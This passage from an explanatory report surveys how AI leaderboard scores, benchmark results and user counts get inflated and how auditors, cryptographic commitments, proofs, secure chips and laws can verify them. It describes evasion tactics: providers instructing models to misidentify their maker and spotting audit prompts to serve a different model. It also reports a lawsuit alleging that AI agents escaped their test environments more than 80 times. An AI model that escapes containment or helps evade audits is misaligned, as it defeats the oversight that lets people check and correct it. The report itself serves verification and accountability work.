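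Only the battles that the researchers collected themselves could reveal private variants. At 150 battles a day, they would have had a 22% chance of missing a variant that was tested for one day and appeared in 1% of that day's battles. If the variant stayed for a week at the same rate, they would have had almost no chance of missing it. They were therefore most likely to miss variants that were tested briefly.

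Identifying the makers was harder than finding the variants, because it depended on the models' answers. Two of Google's variants gave about 220 informative replies each, but three of those attributed to Meta gave only one each. An Amazon model called "raspberry" usually did not identify its maker and named Amazon in only three replies.

Relying on models' answers about their identity could easily lead to a false accusation. Five of Arena's own experimental systems said they were ChatGPT. The researchers attributed them to Arena only because their code names marked them as routers, which pass each question to another company's model. If the names had been less revealing, the researchers would have counted eight private variants for OpenAI instead of three. Two Nvidia models mentioned Meta because Nvidia had built them on Llama, so a simple search for "Meta" would have credited them to the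 wrong company.

A provider can also instruct its model to misidentify its maker. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, gave three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba a hidden instruction that they were Meta's Llama. The models then named their real makers much less often, although some contradicted the instruction. A provider could do the same to hide its variants, and a competitor might be blamed.

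Arena could defeat this kind of audit as well. Software that asks the same question 150 times a day is easy to recognise, and an operator could block it or show it different models. The logins and CAPTCHAs that protect a site from vote rigging also make it harder for researchers to collect battles.

An outsider can learn more by planting models whose quality is known. Without the voting records, it is hard to tell whether a gap between two models reflects quality, luck or the operator's choices, but a gap between identical models can't reflect quality. Singh and colleagues planted one identical pair, and the 17-point gap between the two was well within what luck could produce, so it doesn't prove that Arena favoured either one.

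Entering many pairs of identical models would properly test the published margins of error. If the margins were accurate, about 5% of pairs would differ in score by more than the margin on their difference. Five or more such gaps among 20 pairs would happen by luck only about once in 400 tries, so that result would suggest the margins were too narrow. With 3,000 votes per copy, however, the test would use 120,000 votes from volunteers. It would also need the help of a company with models to enter, and the operator would have to not know about the test.

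### With access to the model

Anyone who can send questions to two services can check whether they run the same model. A model usually gives a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so an auditor needs to compare the whole range of answers from each service rather than a single answer from each.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this by measuring how similar the answers are. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same token or character. They then calculate

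D = (average match within service A) + (average match within service B) − 2 × (average match between A and B)

Suppose two answers from the same service typically match at 12 positions, but answers from different services match at only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If both services run the same model, answers should match equally often within and between services, so D should be close to zero. To check whether 6 could be luck, the auditor can pool the answers, repeatedly split them into two random groups, and recalculate D each time to see how often it reaches 6.

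In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77% of altered models and wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones. The alterations included watermarks and quantisation, which means storing a model's parameters less precisely to save memory. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test did so reliably for every pair of models except some from the Llama family, where it was right about three-quarters of the time.

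Gao and colleagues then audited 31 services that nine companies offered in the summer of 2024, all supposedly running Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 of them. With a 1% false-alarm rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 31 on average. One of Perplexity's services differed from the original Llama model about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model, did. Each audit cost between less than 2 cents and 93 cents.

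These results show that the services behaved differently from Meta's published models, but don't establish that anyone meant to deceive customers. A company may have quantised the model or misconfigured it. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test. The researchers disclosed this and said they had not shown the results to any of the audited companies before publication.

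Cai and colleagues found the method less reliable. On smaller models, it detected quantisation less than 20% of the time. They also trained classifiers to recognise quantised models from their text, but the classifiers did no better than guessing. These results suggest that an auditor will usually notice a completely different model but may well miss a cheaper version of the right one.

A provider can make detection harder still by answering only some requests with the cheaper model. It can also watch for signs of an audit, such as well-known test questions or the same prompt sent many times, and answer those requests with the real model. Gao and colleagues' method is vulnerable to this because it sends each prompt about ten times.

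Newer methods can work with one answer per prompt, which looks more like ordinary use. In the rank-based uniformity test, as *DiFR* (2025) explains it, the auditor typically generates 100 answers to each prompt on a trusted copy of the model and ranks the service's answer among them. If the models match, every rank is equally likely. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead look for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write:

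1. Run the claimed model on the auditor's own computer and measure how surprising each token of an answer is to it, compared with what the model itself would normally produce.
2. Combine these measurements into one score, z, for each answer. A z above 3 means the answer is very unusual for that model.
3. Adjust for temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are, so that an honest service with a different setting does not look suspicious.
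4. Count the answers that still have a z above 3, and flag the service if there are more than an honest one would produce. In most of the tests, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

They tested 26 apparently honest services for two open-weight models. The false-alarm rate was below 1% for most of them and never above 6.9%. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents and took a few minutes of computing. The chance of catching a cheating provider varied much more. The table shows how often the method detected a provider that secretly answered 10% of requests for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with another model.

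| Model secretly used | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, run by an outside company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, run by its own developer | 42% | 0% |

As the last row shows, the method never caught the substitution of an older model when the answers were long. This makes insiders harder to catch, because a developer has easy access to its own older models. The older methods did worse. When Mei and colleagues adjusted the rank-based test and Gao and colleagues' test to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither caught any of the main 10% substitutions they tried with 200 requests.

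The settings an auditor treats as honest strongly affect which services get accused. Many services use settings that discourage a model from repeating itself. When Mei and colleagues left these settings out of their comparison, the method wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service in 27% of audits of short answers, compared with 3.5% when they included them. A service that openly added its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones.

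Changing a model's reasoning effort can cause a similar error. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that flagged a different model 78% of the time and a small change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged the same model 61% of the time when the reasoning effort changed from minimum to high. Such a flag could still be useful to a buyer, even though the company hadn't swapped its model, because lower effort can reduce performance. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, scored 8 points lower on Artificial Analysis's index at low effort than at maximum.

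Mei and colleagues' method might have worked on Llama 4. LMArena published more than 2,000 battles involving Meta's experimental version, and the released version was available to download. An auditor could have calculated how much probability the released model assigned to the experimental version's answers. Even a clear difference between the versions would not have shown whether Meta had used another model or the same one with different instructions.

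For closed models, outsiders have no trusted copy to compare against. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that they typically see only the ordinary user interface, and its method relies on the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services display. Outsiders can still compare a service with itself. They can save its answers on the day a score appears and compare them with new answers a month later, or compare the answers a known evaluator's account receives with those an ordinary customer's account receives. A provider could defeat the second check by recognising both accounts. An honest provider might fail either check if it was testing an update on some of its customers.

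Re-running a published test is simpler, and it checks the number people saw. But it is not very precise. On a test with 500 questions, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so an auditor could easily miss a score inflated by 2 points. A provider could also defeat a re-run by recognising the questions. New questions of the same kind avoid this, though they may be easier or harder than the originals.

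A failed re-run doesn't prove that the developer inflated its score. Evaluators often test open-weight models through other companies' services, and when Gao and colleagues audited some of these services, about a third didn't match the original models. When users complained about Llama 4's uneven quality, Meta blamed services that had not finished setting it up. An auditor can check this kind of explanation by downloading the model and running the test on it directly.

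### With activity data

Fake accounts are hard to spot one at a time but easier to find in groups. If two programmers each star 20 GitHub projects chosen at random from 100,000, the chance that they share even one is about 0.4%. If 50 accounts all star the same ten projects in the same month, coincidence is not a plausible explanation. An auditor can list every account, what it starred and when, then search for groups whose lists overlap far more than expected by chance. The study of fake GitHub stars by He, Kapravelos and colleagues used a search of this kind.

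Real people do not choose at random, so some honest groups look suspicious. If a teacher asked 60 students to star the ten tools they would use in a course, the students could exactly match the study's pattern for coordinated accounts. The study also required fake stars to make up a large share of a project's total, which protects popular tools from being wrongly flagged but not small ones. Even a correct result doesn't reveal who paid, and a competitor could buy stars for a project to discredit it.

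A buyer could avoid detection by spreading the stars over several months or by using more accounts for fewer projects each. This would cost more, and the project would be less likely to appear on GitHub's list of currently popular projects. This detection method is far less useful against a company that inflates its own user count, because GitHub's stars are public, while a chatbot's user records belong to the company, which can delete the evidence or refuse to share it.

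The same approach could help an arena find employees who share the work of rigging votes. One person who votes for a model in six out of six even battles is unremarkable, since one in 64 honest voters would do so by chance. Chance could not explain a hundred colleagues all doing it. But the auditor has to group accounts by something other than their votes, such as their internet addresses or when they joined. Among 100,000 honest voters with six such battles each, about 1,560 would favour the model every time, and grouping them by their votes would make them look like conspirators. Grouping by address or joining date would still miss employees who vote from home on old personal accounts.

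To check a company's claims about its users, outsiders need data that doesn't come from the company. A research firm can recruit a panel of people who let it record which apps and websites they use, or it can survey a representative sample. If 10% of the panel uses a chatbot, about 10% of the population probably does too.

A a survey panel can expose a large exaggeration but not a small one. The European Union has about 450 million people, so its threshold of 45 million users for the heaviest duties is about 10% of the population. A perfectly representative panel of 10,000 people would estimate a 10% share to within 0.6 percentage points, or about 2.6 million people. That is precise enough to confirm that ChatGPT's search feature had grown from 41 million users to 120 million, but not to show whether Roblox, which reported about 46.6 million, was above the threshold. For a product used by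 one person in 1,000, the panel would include only about ten users, and the estimate could be wrong by 60% or more.

Panels and surveys also miss some kinds of use. A panel that records people's own phones will miss a coding assistant they use only on a work computer, and a panel of adults will miss many of Roblox's players. OpenAI's EU figure counts people who use ChatGPT's web search, but people who answer a survey may not know whether ChatGPT searched the web for them. An honest company that sells mostly to businesses could therefore appear to report twice as many users as it has.

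Comparing changes over time avoids part of this problem. If a panel consistently captures 60% of a product's users, it will underestimate the total but still measure growth correctly. If a company said its users had tripled when the panel showed a 10% rise, the discrepancy would need explaining, though there could be an innocent reason, such as a large contract with employers whose computers the panel doesn't cover.

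A company can't manipulate an independent panel as easily as its own records, because it doesn't know who the panel's members are. But it can still raise the panel's count by having its app preinstalled on new phones, where an accidental button press opens it, unless the panel also records what people do in the app. The firm that runs the panel may also sell its data to the companies it measures, which would give it the same conflict of interest as Arena.

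## What verifiable reporting requires

Outsiders have to hunt for signs of inflation because companies rarely publish figures in a form that anyone can check. A company could report its figures so that readers don't have to take its word. Such a report has to establish five things:

- Completeness: the report includes every result, so nobody can hide the bad ones.
- Identity: the model named in the report is the model that somebody measured.
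- Correct counting: the figure follows from the records by the stated rule.
- Genuine inputs: the votes, sessions or tasks in the records are what readers take them to be.
- Independent confirmation: someone with no stake in the figure can check all of this.

A figure can pass several of these tests and still mislead. Meta's score of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick came from real votes that Arena had, as far as anyone knows, counted correctly, but the votes were for a different model. Moltbook's database listed 1.5 million agents, but one person with a script could have registered most of them.

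### OpenAI's 46% estimate

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks assigned by its own researchers without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate in October was 46%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that this rate was 23% in March, and that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. No outsider can check these numbers, which bear on how fast AI is speeding up its own development. Nobody has alleged that OpenAI inflated them, and the company published cautions alongside them.

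In September, OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent that examines and sorts records, called an "agentic classifier", judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and graph points that covered fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It updated the method for the November comparison.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes is reasonable, but it can change the result a lot. Suppose researchers hand over 1,000 tasks, of which 322 succeed, 378 fail and 300 are unclear. The success rate among the clear cases is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32%, if all the unclear tasks failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded. The classifier can also make mistakes. If it marked 10% of failed tasks as successes and 5% of successful tasks as failures, a measured rate of 46% would mean a true rate of about 42%.

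The rise since March is harder to interpret because researchers may have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI pointed out. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. If monitoring grew from half of these tasks to 70%, the combined success rate would rise from 52% to 63% without the agents getting better at either kind.

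Other companies' figures don't provide a cross-check. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task under human supervision, which is a different standard. Claude also produced some of the ratings.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks OpenAI has set the standard for transparency, and he wants Anthropic and others to publish data of the same detail and quality. The detail helps readers interpret the estimate, but all of it comes from records that only OpenAI holds. An auditor who drew 400 of the tasks at random and judged them independently could check the success rate to within about 5 percentage points. The auditor would need access to OpenAI's records, but OpenAI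 would not have to publish them.

### Commitments and public logs

Cryptography lets a provider bind itself to a record before it knows the result, without revealing what the record contains. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 64 characters long. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and for the functions in common use nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one. A provider can use this to commit to a variant before testing it:

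1. It writes a record containing the fingerprint of the variant's parameters, its system prompt, its settings and its code name.
2. It adds a long random number, r, and publishes the fingerprint c = H(record, r).
3. After the test it reveals the record and r, and anyone can recompute c to confirm that the record is unchanged.

The random number stops competitors from guessing likely records and hashing each one to look for a match. Hashing takes little computing time. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 800 gigabytes. A computer that hashes one gigabyte a second can process that in about 13 minutes.

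Commitments are useful only if nobody can delete them unnoticed, so they belong in an append-only log. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs and continues until a single hash, called the root, covers the whole log. If anyone alters or removes an old entry, the root changes. The operator can prove that an entry is in a log of a million with only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Web browsers rely on logs of this kind to catch wrongly issued security certificates. Outsiders still have to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

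If Arena had required a log entry for every variant before its first battle, Meta would have had to make 27 entries before it released Llama 4. The entries would not have told readers what the variants were, but readers would have known to expect 27 results. If Meta had published only one score, readers would have seen that 26 were missing. If it had published all 27, they could have discounted the highest by about 13 points, assuming equally good variants with 3,000 votes each. The log would also have made it possible to enforce Singh and colleagues' proposed ban on withdrawing scores.

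Anyone could have used the same entries to detect the substitution. Once Meta revealed the record for the model that scored 1417, they could have downloaded the released Maverick, hashed it and found that the fingerprints differed. This check works only for open-weight models, and only if the provider hashes the files in the form it later releases.

Arena could still let a favoured provider skip the log. But every battle on the public site reveals a code name after the vote, so any visitor who saw a name missing from the log would have evidence of the omission. A harder problem is that a log can reveal missing results but can't force anyone to supply them. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register drug trials in advance since 2005, largely to make missing results visible, and some registered trials still never report. An arena would need a penalty, such as leaving a model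 off the leaderboard until its provider has published every required result.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Customers can't hash a closed model, because they never receive its parameters. A zero-knowledge proof gets around this by letting one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied the idea to test scores:

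1. The provider commits to the model's parameters.
2. It runs the model on a public set of questions and produces a proof that the committed parameters gave each answer.
3. It publishes the answers, the proofs and the score.
4. Anyone can check the proofs and recalculate the score from the answers.

*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers research on such proofs going back to 2017, including work on proving how someone trained a model, how it performed on a test and which model gave an answer. The proofs required too much computation to be used on large models. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported that the best methods were thousands of times slower than running the model, citing a result from 2024.

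In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype it built with researchers at MIT, EPFL in Switzerland and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from that model. The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports how much time, storage and computing FlashProve requires. Committing to Maverick's parameters takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One high-end chip then proves about 110 tokens a second. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is 18.78 megabytes, and checking it takes about 17 seconds. Per chip, proving takes about 72 times as much computing as running the model normally, and about 94 times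 as much under the heaviest load tested.

The time and storage required are acceptable for a benchmark. For 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each, one chip would need about 78 minutes to produce the proofs. They would take up about 9 gigabytes, and a reader could check them all in under two and a half hours. If a reasoning model used 20,000 tokens per question, producing the proofs at the same speed would take about 25 hours.

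A service with millions of customers could prove a random sample of its answers, but proving every answer would take too much computing. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to the computing it already does. If a provider secretly used a cheaper model for 10% of a million answers, about 100 of the 1,000 sampled answers would come from the cheaper model. The provider must not know in advance which answers customers will ask it to prove. It must also be able to reproduce its answers exactly, which is difficult because chips can get slightly different results when they add the same numbers in a different order.

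FlashProve's developers won't promise that their paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. A provider with a valid proof can still inflate its score by training the committed model on the test questions, or by running the test 20 times with different instructions and publishing the best run. The proof shows which model ran and that its score was counted correctly. The provider would also need to log each run in advance to show that it had reported all of them.

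Auditors who have a copy of the model can use a method that takes much less computation. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. The auditor repeats the calculations and compares the results with the fingerprint, which can reveal a changed model. Only someone with a copy of the model can do this check, so for a closed model the public would have to trust the auditor.

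### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in encrypted memory that even the machine's owner cannot normally read or alter. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program and data it loaded, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. *Attestable Audits* (2025) builds an evaluation on this feature. The provider loads its model into the protected area, and the auditor loads the questions and the marking program. The chip runs the test, and a signed result goes into a public registry. The paper's prototype ran standard tests on Llama 3.1.

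This arrangement has an advantage over a proof on public questions because it hides the questions from the provider as well as the parameters from the auditor. The provider can't train on questions it hasn't seen, at least until the auditor reuses them.

The weak point is physical access. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that users must trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and that the chips give limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. This matters a great deal when the suspected insider is a provider running the test in its own data centre. An auditor could run the test elsewhere, but current systems generally can't handle the most powerful models, whose parameters take up several terabytes of memory. Many at the workshop still thought existing methods could prove which version of a model is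 running.

### Counting votes in public

Neither proofs about models nor secure chips would stop an arena from dropping votes before it calculates the scores. Cryptographers have designed elections that let voters catch this:

1. The voter's device encrypts the vote and posts it on a public board, and the voter keeps a receipt.
2. The voter can check that the encrypted vote is still on the board.
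3. Anyone can add up the encrypted votes without reading them, because the encryption has the property that Enc(a) × Enc(b) = Enc(a + b).
4. Several trustees jointly decrypt only the total and publish a proof that they did so correctly.

An arena can compute a plain Bradley-Terry ranking using only the number of times each model beat each other model. Three hundred models form 44,850 pairs, so publishing the totals would be easy. Correcting for the length and formatting of answers would require more detail about each battle.

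Arena could use something simpler than encryption, since the sensitive parts of a battle are the user's prompt and identity. It could log a fingerprint of every vote as it arrives, give the voter a copy as a receipt, and then publish the votes without the prompts. At 200 bytes each, 5 million votes would take up one gigabyte, and Arena's scoring code is already public, so others could recompute the scores. Suppose Arena secretly switched 80 votes to raise a model by 2 points. If one voter in 20 checked their receipt against the published votes, there would be a 98% chance that at least one of the 80 affected voters would notice.

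With the simpler method, a receipt shows how someone voted, so a provider could pay people for receipts that favour its model or ask its staff to hand theirs in. Election designers avoid this with receipts that don't reveal the choice, which is one reason to accept the extra work of encryption. But encryption also adds risks. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members invented much of this technology, had to repeat an election because a trustee had lost a key.

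### One account for each person

A verifiable count can still include 2,000 accounts that belong to one person. Proof of personhood aims to prevent this without making voters give their names to the arena. An issuer first checks that someone is a real person who has not registered before, perhaps with a passport or an iris scan, and puts a credential on the person's phone. When the person joins a site, the phone proves in zero knowledge that it holds a valid credential. It also sends a code calculated from the person's secret and the site's name. The code stays the same on every visit, so the site can limit each person to one account. Each site receives a different code, so companies can't use it to track people across sites.

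Voters then have to trust the issuer, which may have interests of its own. World, the best-known iris-scanning project, comes from a company that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded. An arena that relied only on World would depend on a company with ties to one of the providers it ranks. It would also lose people who refuse to scan their eyes just to vote.

Even a perfect count of votes from verified people would not show that the votes were honest. Suppose a model wins half of 9,500 honest battles, and its maker's employees recognise it in another 500 and vote for it every time. It has now won 5,250 of 10,000 battles, or 52.5%, which raises its score by about 17 points. Every vote came from a real person, and every receipt would match. Anyone who recalculated the ranking would get the same inflated score, and the proofs might make readers trust it more.

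An arena could ask voters whether they work for a provider and exclude those who say they do. Some would lie, but a provider that organised its staff to vote would have to ask them to lie as well, which would leave more evidence and give more people a reason to object. Statistical tests of the voting records might catch some of those who lie.

| Technique | What it can establish | What it leaves open | Main cost |
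|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments in a public log | Completeness, and identity for open-weight models | Whether the inputs were genuine | Minutes of hashing per model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Identity and correct counting | Repeated runs, training on the test | About 72 times the computing |
| Secure hardware | Identity and correct counting, with secret questions | Physical attacks, repeated runs | Special chips with limited memory |
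| Verifiable vote count | Completeness and correct counting of votes | Who voted and why | Receipts that voters must check |
| Proof of personhood | Part of genuine inputs: one account per person | Employers, bribes and motives | An issuer to trust, and fewer voters |

All five let outsiders confirm something for themselves, though with secure hardware they must also trust the manufacturer. None of the five could show whether OpenAI's classifier judged research tasks fairly, because checking that requires a person with access to the records.

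### Outside auditors

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out one of the deepest outside checks of an AI company's internal figures in 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores were rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

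This access revealed a difference outsiders could not have seen. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public wording was consistent with its central estimate, which it considered more likely to be too high than too low. Even so, readers would have drawn different conclusions from the two versions.

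In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. But METR had negotiated the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Every audit contract should include that right, because otherwise a company could remove unfavorable evidence and the report would still look complete.

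*Frontier AI Auditing*, the 2026 proposal for rigorous third-party audits, would make this kind of deep access routine. It grades audits by how much assurance they provide, from short examinations of a single system to continuous checks designed to withstand deception, so readers could see how thorough each audit was.

Every version of this idea is hard to fund. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. Charities can pay for a few such assessments, but probably not for a yearly audit of every provider and ranking. If the companies choose and pay their own auditors, they recreate the conflict of interest that damaged credit ratings. A regulator could instead collect a fee from all the companies and assign the auditors itself.

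### Whistleblowers

Employees may know what a company didn't show its auditors. Suppose 20 people know that a provider served a special model to an evaluator, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 18%, well above the 5% at which cheating stopped being worthwhile in the earlier example.

Legal protection depends on what the employee reports. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, covers developers of the largest models. It protects certain safety staff who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the Act. The biggest developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report internally. These rules would not normally cover an employee who revealed a rigged popularity ranking, but the state's general labour law protects people who report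 what they reasonably believe is a violation of any law.

American federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. People whose information leads the Securities and Exchange Commission to impose penalties of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. This gives someone at a listed AI company a strong reason to report a false user count that misled investors. The European Union's whistleblower directive covers breaches of consumer law and, since August 2026, of the AI Act.

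### What the law requires

No law in these three jurisdictions requires a provider to disclose how many private variants it tested. Their laws do ban many false statements, and some of these bans could apply to an inflated figure.

| | False statements | Fake popularity | Independent audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Bans on misleading business practices and on misleading claims about catastrophic AI risk | General ban on misleading practices | Not required by SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
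| US federal | Bans on deceptive trade practices and on misleading investors | 2024 rule against fake reviews and fake social media influence | Annual accounts of listed companies |
| European Union | Bans on misleading consumers and on giving regulators misleading information about general-purpose models | Ban on fake consumer reviews and endorsements | Yearly audits of very large platforms and search engines |

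SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation, but it excuses a developer's good-faith statements if they were reasonable at the time. A false figure for how often a model helps people build biological weapons could count as a claim about catastrophic risk, unlike a false rank on Arena's leaderboard.

California's older Unfair Competition Law is broader. The state's Attorney General sued OpenAI under it in November 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by assuring people that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The case concerns agents that escaped those environments, not an inflated metric, and the state has not yet proved its allegations. But it could help settle when a company's general assurances about safety count as deception.

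The complaint also shows how hard it can be to get a complete account of incidents. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. If that is right, even an attorney general with subpoenas could not get the full list that a public log would have provided from the start.

The federal rule on fake reviews bans buying fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers or views from bots, to misrepresent someone's importance for commercial gain. It is unclear whether GitHub stars or anonymous votes on Arena count. Omitting information is also illegal if the omission would mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A regulator could argue that Meta's prominent use of the experimental model's score met that test, and Meta could reply that it had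 named the version.

Listed companies must have their annual accounts audited, but the audit covers revenue, not weekly users or tokens. In guidance from 2020, the Securities and Exchange Commission tells companies that report such metrics to define them, explain how they calculate them and disclose important changes of method. Following this guidance would prevent the worst confusion over definitions, but nobody outside the company has to recount the users.

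The European Union comes closest to requiring checked figures, though neither its Digital Services Act nor its AI Act requires anyone to audit a leaderboard. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms and search engines must pay for a yearly independent audit of how they meet their main duties, which include publishing user numbers. This rule now covers ChatGPT's search feature. The auditor's fee must not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for giving it misleading information in response to a request.

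### Secrecy, cost and captured auditors

Companies can fairly object that verification would give away secrets. Competitors can learn from the scores of unreleased models how much progress a company has made, and user prompts can contain private information. Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs address much of this objection, because they keep a record secret while preventing the company from changing it later. A provider could also publish its variants' scores six months after the release, when they would be less useful to rivals. But some explanations can't be given without revealing secrets, as METR's redacted report shows, and in those cases the public has to rely on the auditor.

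The concern about expense is easier to answer, because the cheapest remedies address some of the most common problems. Logging 27 variants costs almost nothing. METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, which is little compared with the $100 million a year that companies were paying Arena for evaluations by mid-2026. The same work would be a heavy burden for a university laboratory, so it makes sense to require commitments from everyone but full audits only for figures that people use to judge whether a system is safe.

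Auditors can become too close to the companies they examine, even when the companies don't pay them. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also offered participating companies a "silent exit option". If a company can withdraw from an assessment without anyone disclosing it, readers see only the results of the companies that stayed, which is the same problem as with private variants.

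METR depends on goodwill but has still published criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample.

There is also good evidence that changing who pays auditors makes them more honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then polluted less. Rechecking would be harder for AI audits because they require more judgement than pollution readings, but random assignment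 and central payment would work the same way.

### Remedies for each kind of inflation

| Method of inflation | Most useful remedy | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts that vote | Proof of personhood and limits on votes per person | Borrowed or rented credentials |
| Employees who vote for their own model | Declarations of employer, and an auditor with the voting records | Small numbers of sincere but biased votes |
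| Publishing the best of many variants | A log entry before each test, with every result owed | Results that a provider never supplies, if there is no penalty |
| Clones | You-Rank-We-Rank, with the provider's order fixed before the votes arrive | New clones entered after earlier scores are known |
| Submitting one model and releasing another | Matching fingerprints for open weights, zero-knowledge proofs for closed models | A different system prompt, unless the commitment covers it |
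| Replacing a model after it has a score | Proofs for a random sample of later answers | Changes between samples |
| Training on the test | New, secret questions in secure hardware | Training on very similar questions |
| Dropping or altering votes | Receipts, a public log and published votes | Changes to the votes of people who never check |
| Choosing scoring rules that favour a customer | Announcing rules before calculating their effect, and publishing scores under the old and new rules | Rules whose effect the operator can guess |
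| Generous definitions of use | A fixed public definition and an auditor's recount | Use that fits the definition but has no purpose |
| Bots, bought stars and pointless tokens | An auditor's sample of accounts and sessions | Activity that closely imitates real use |
| Cleaning up only what regulators search for | Random samples that the regulator draws in secret | Rare problems that a sample misses |
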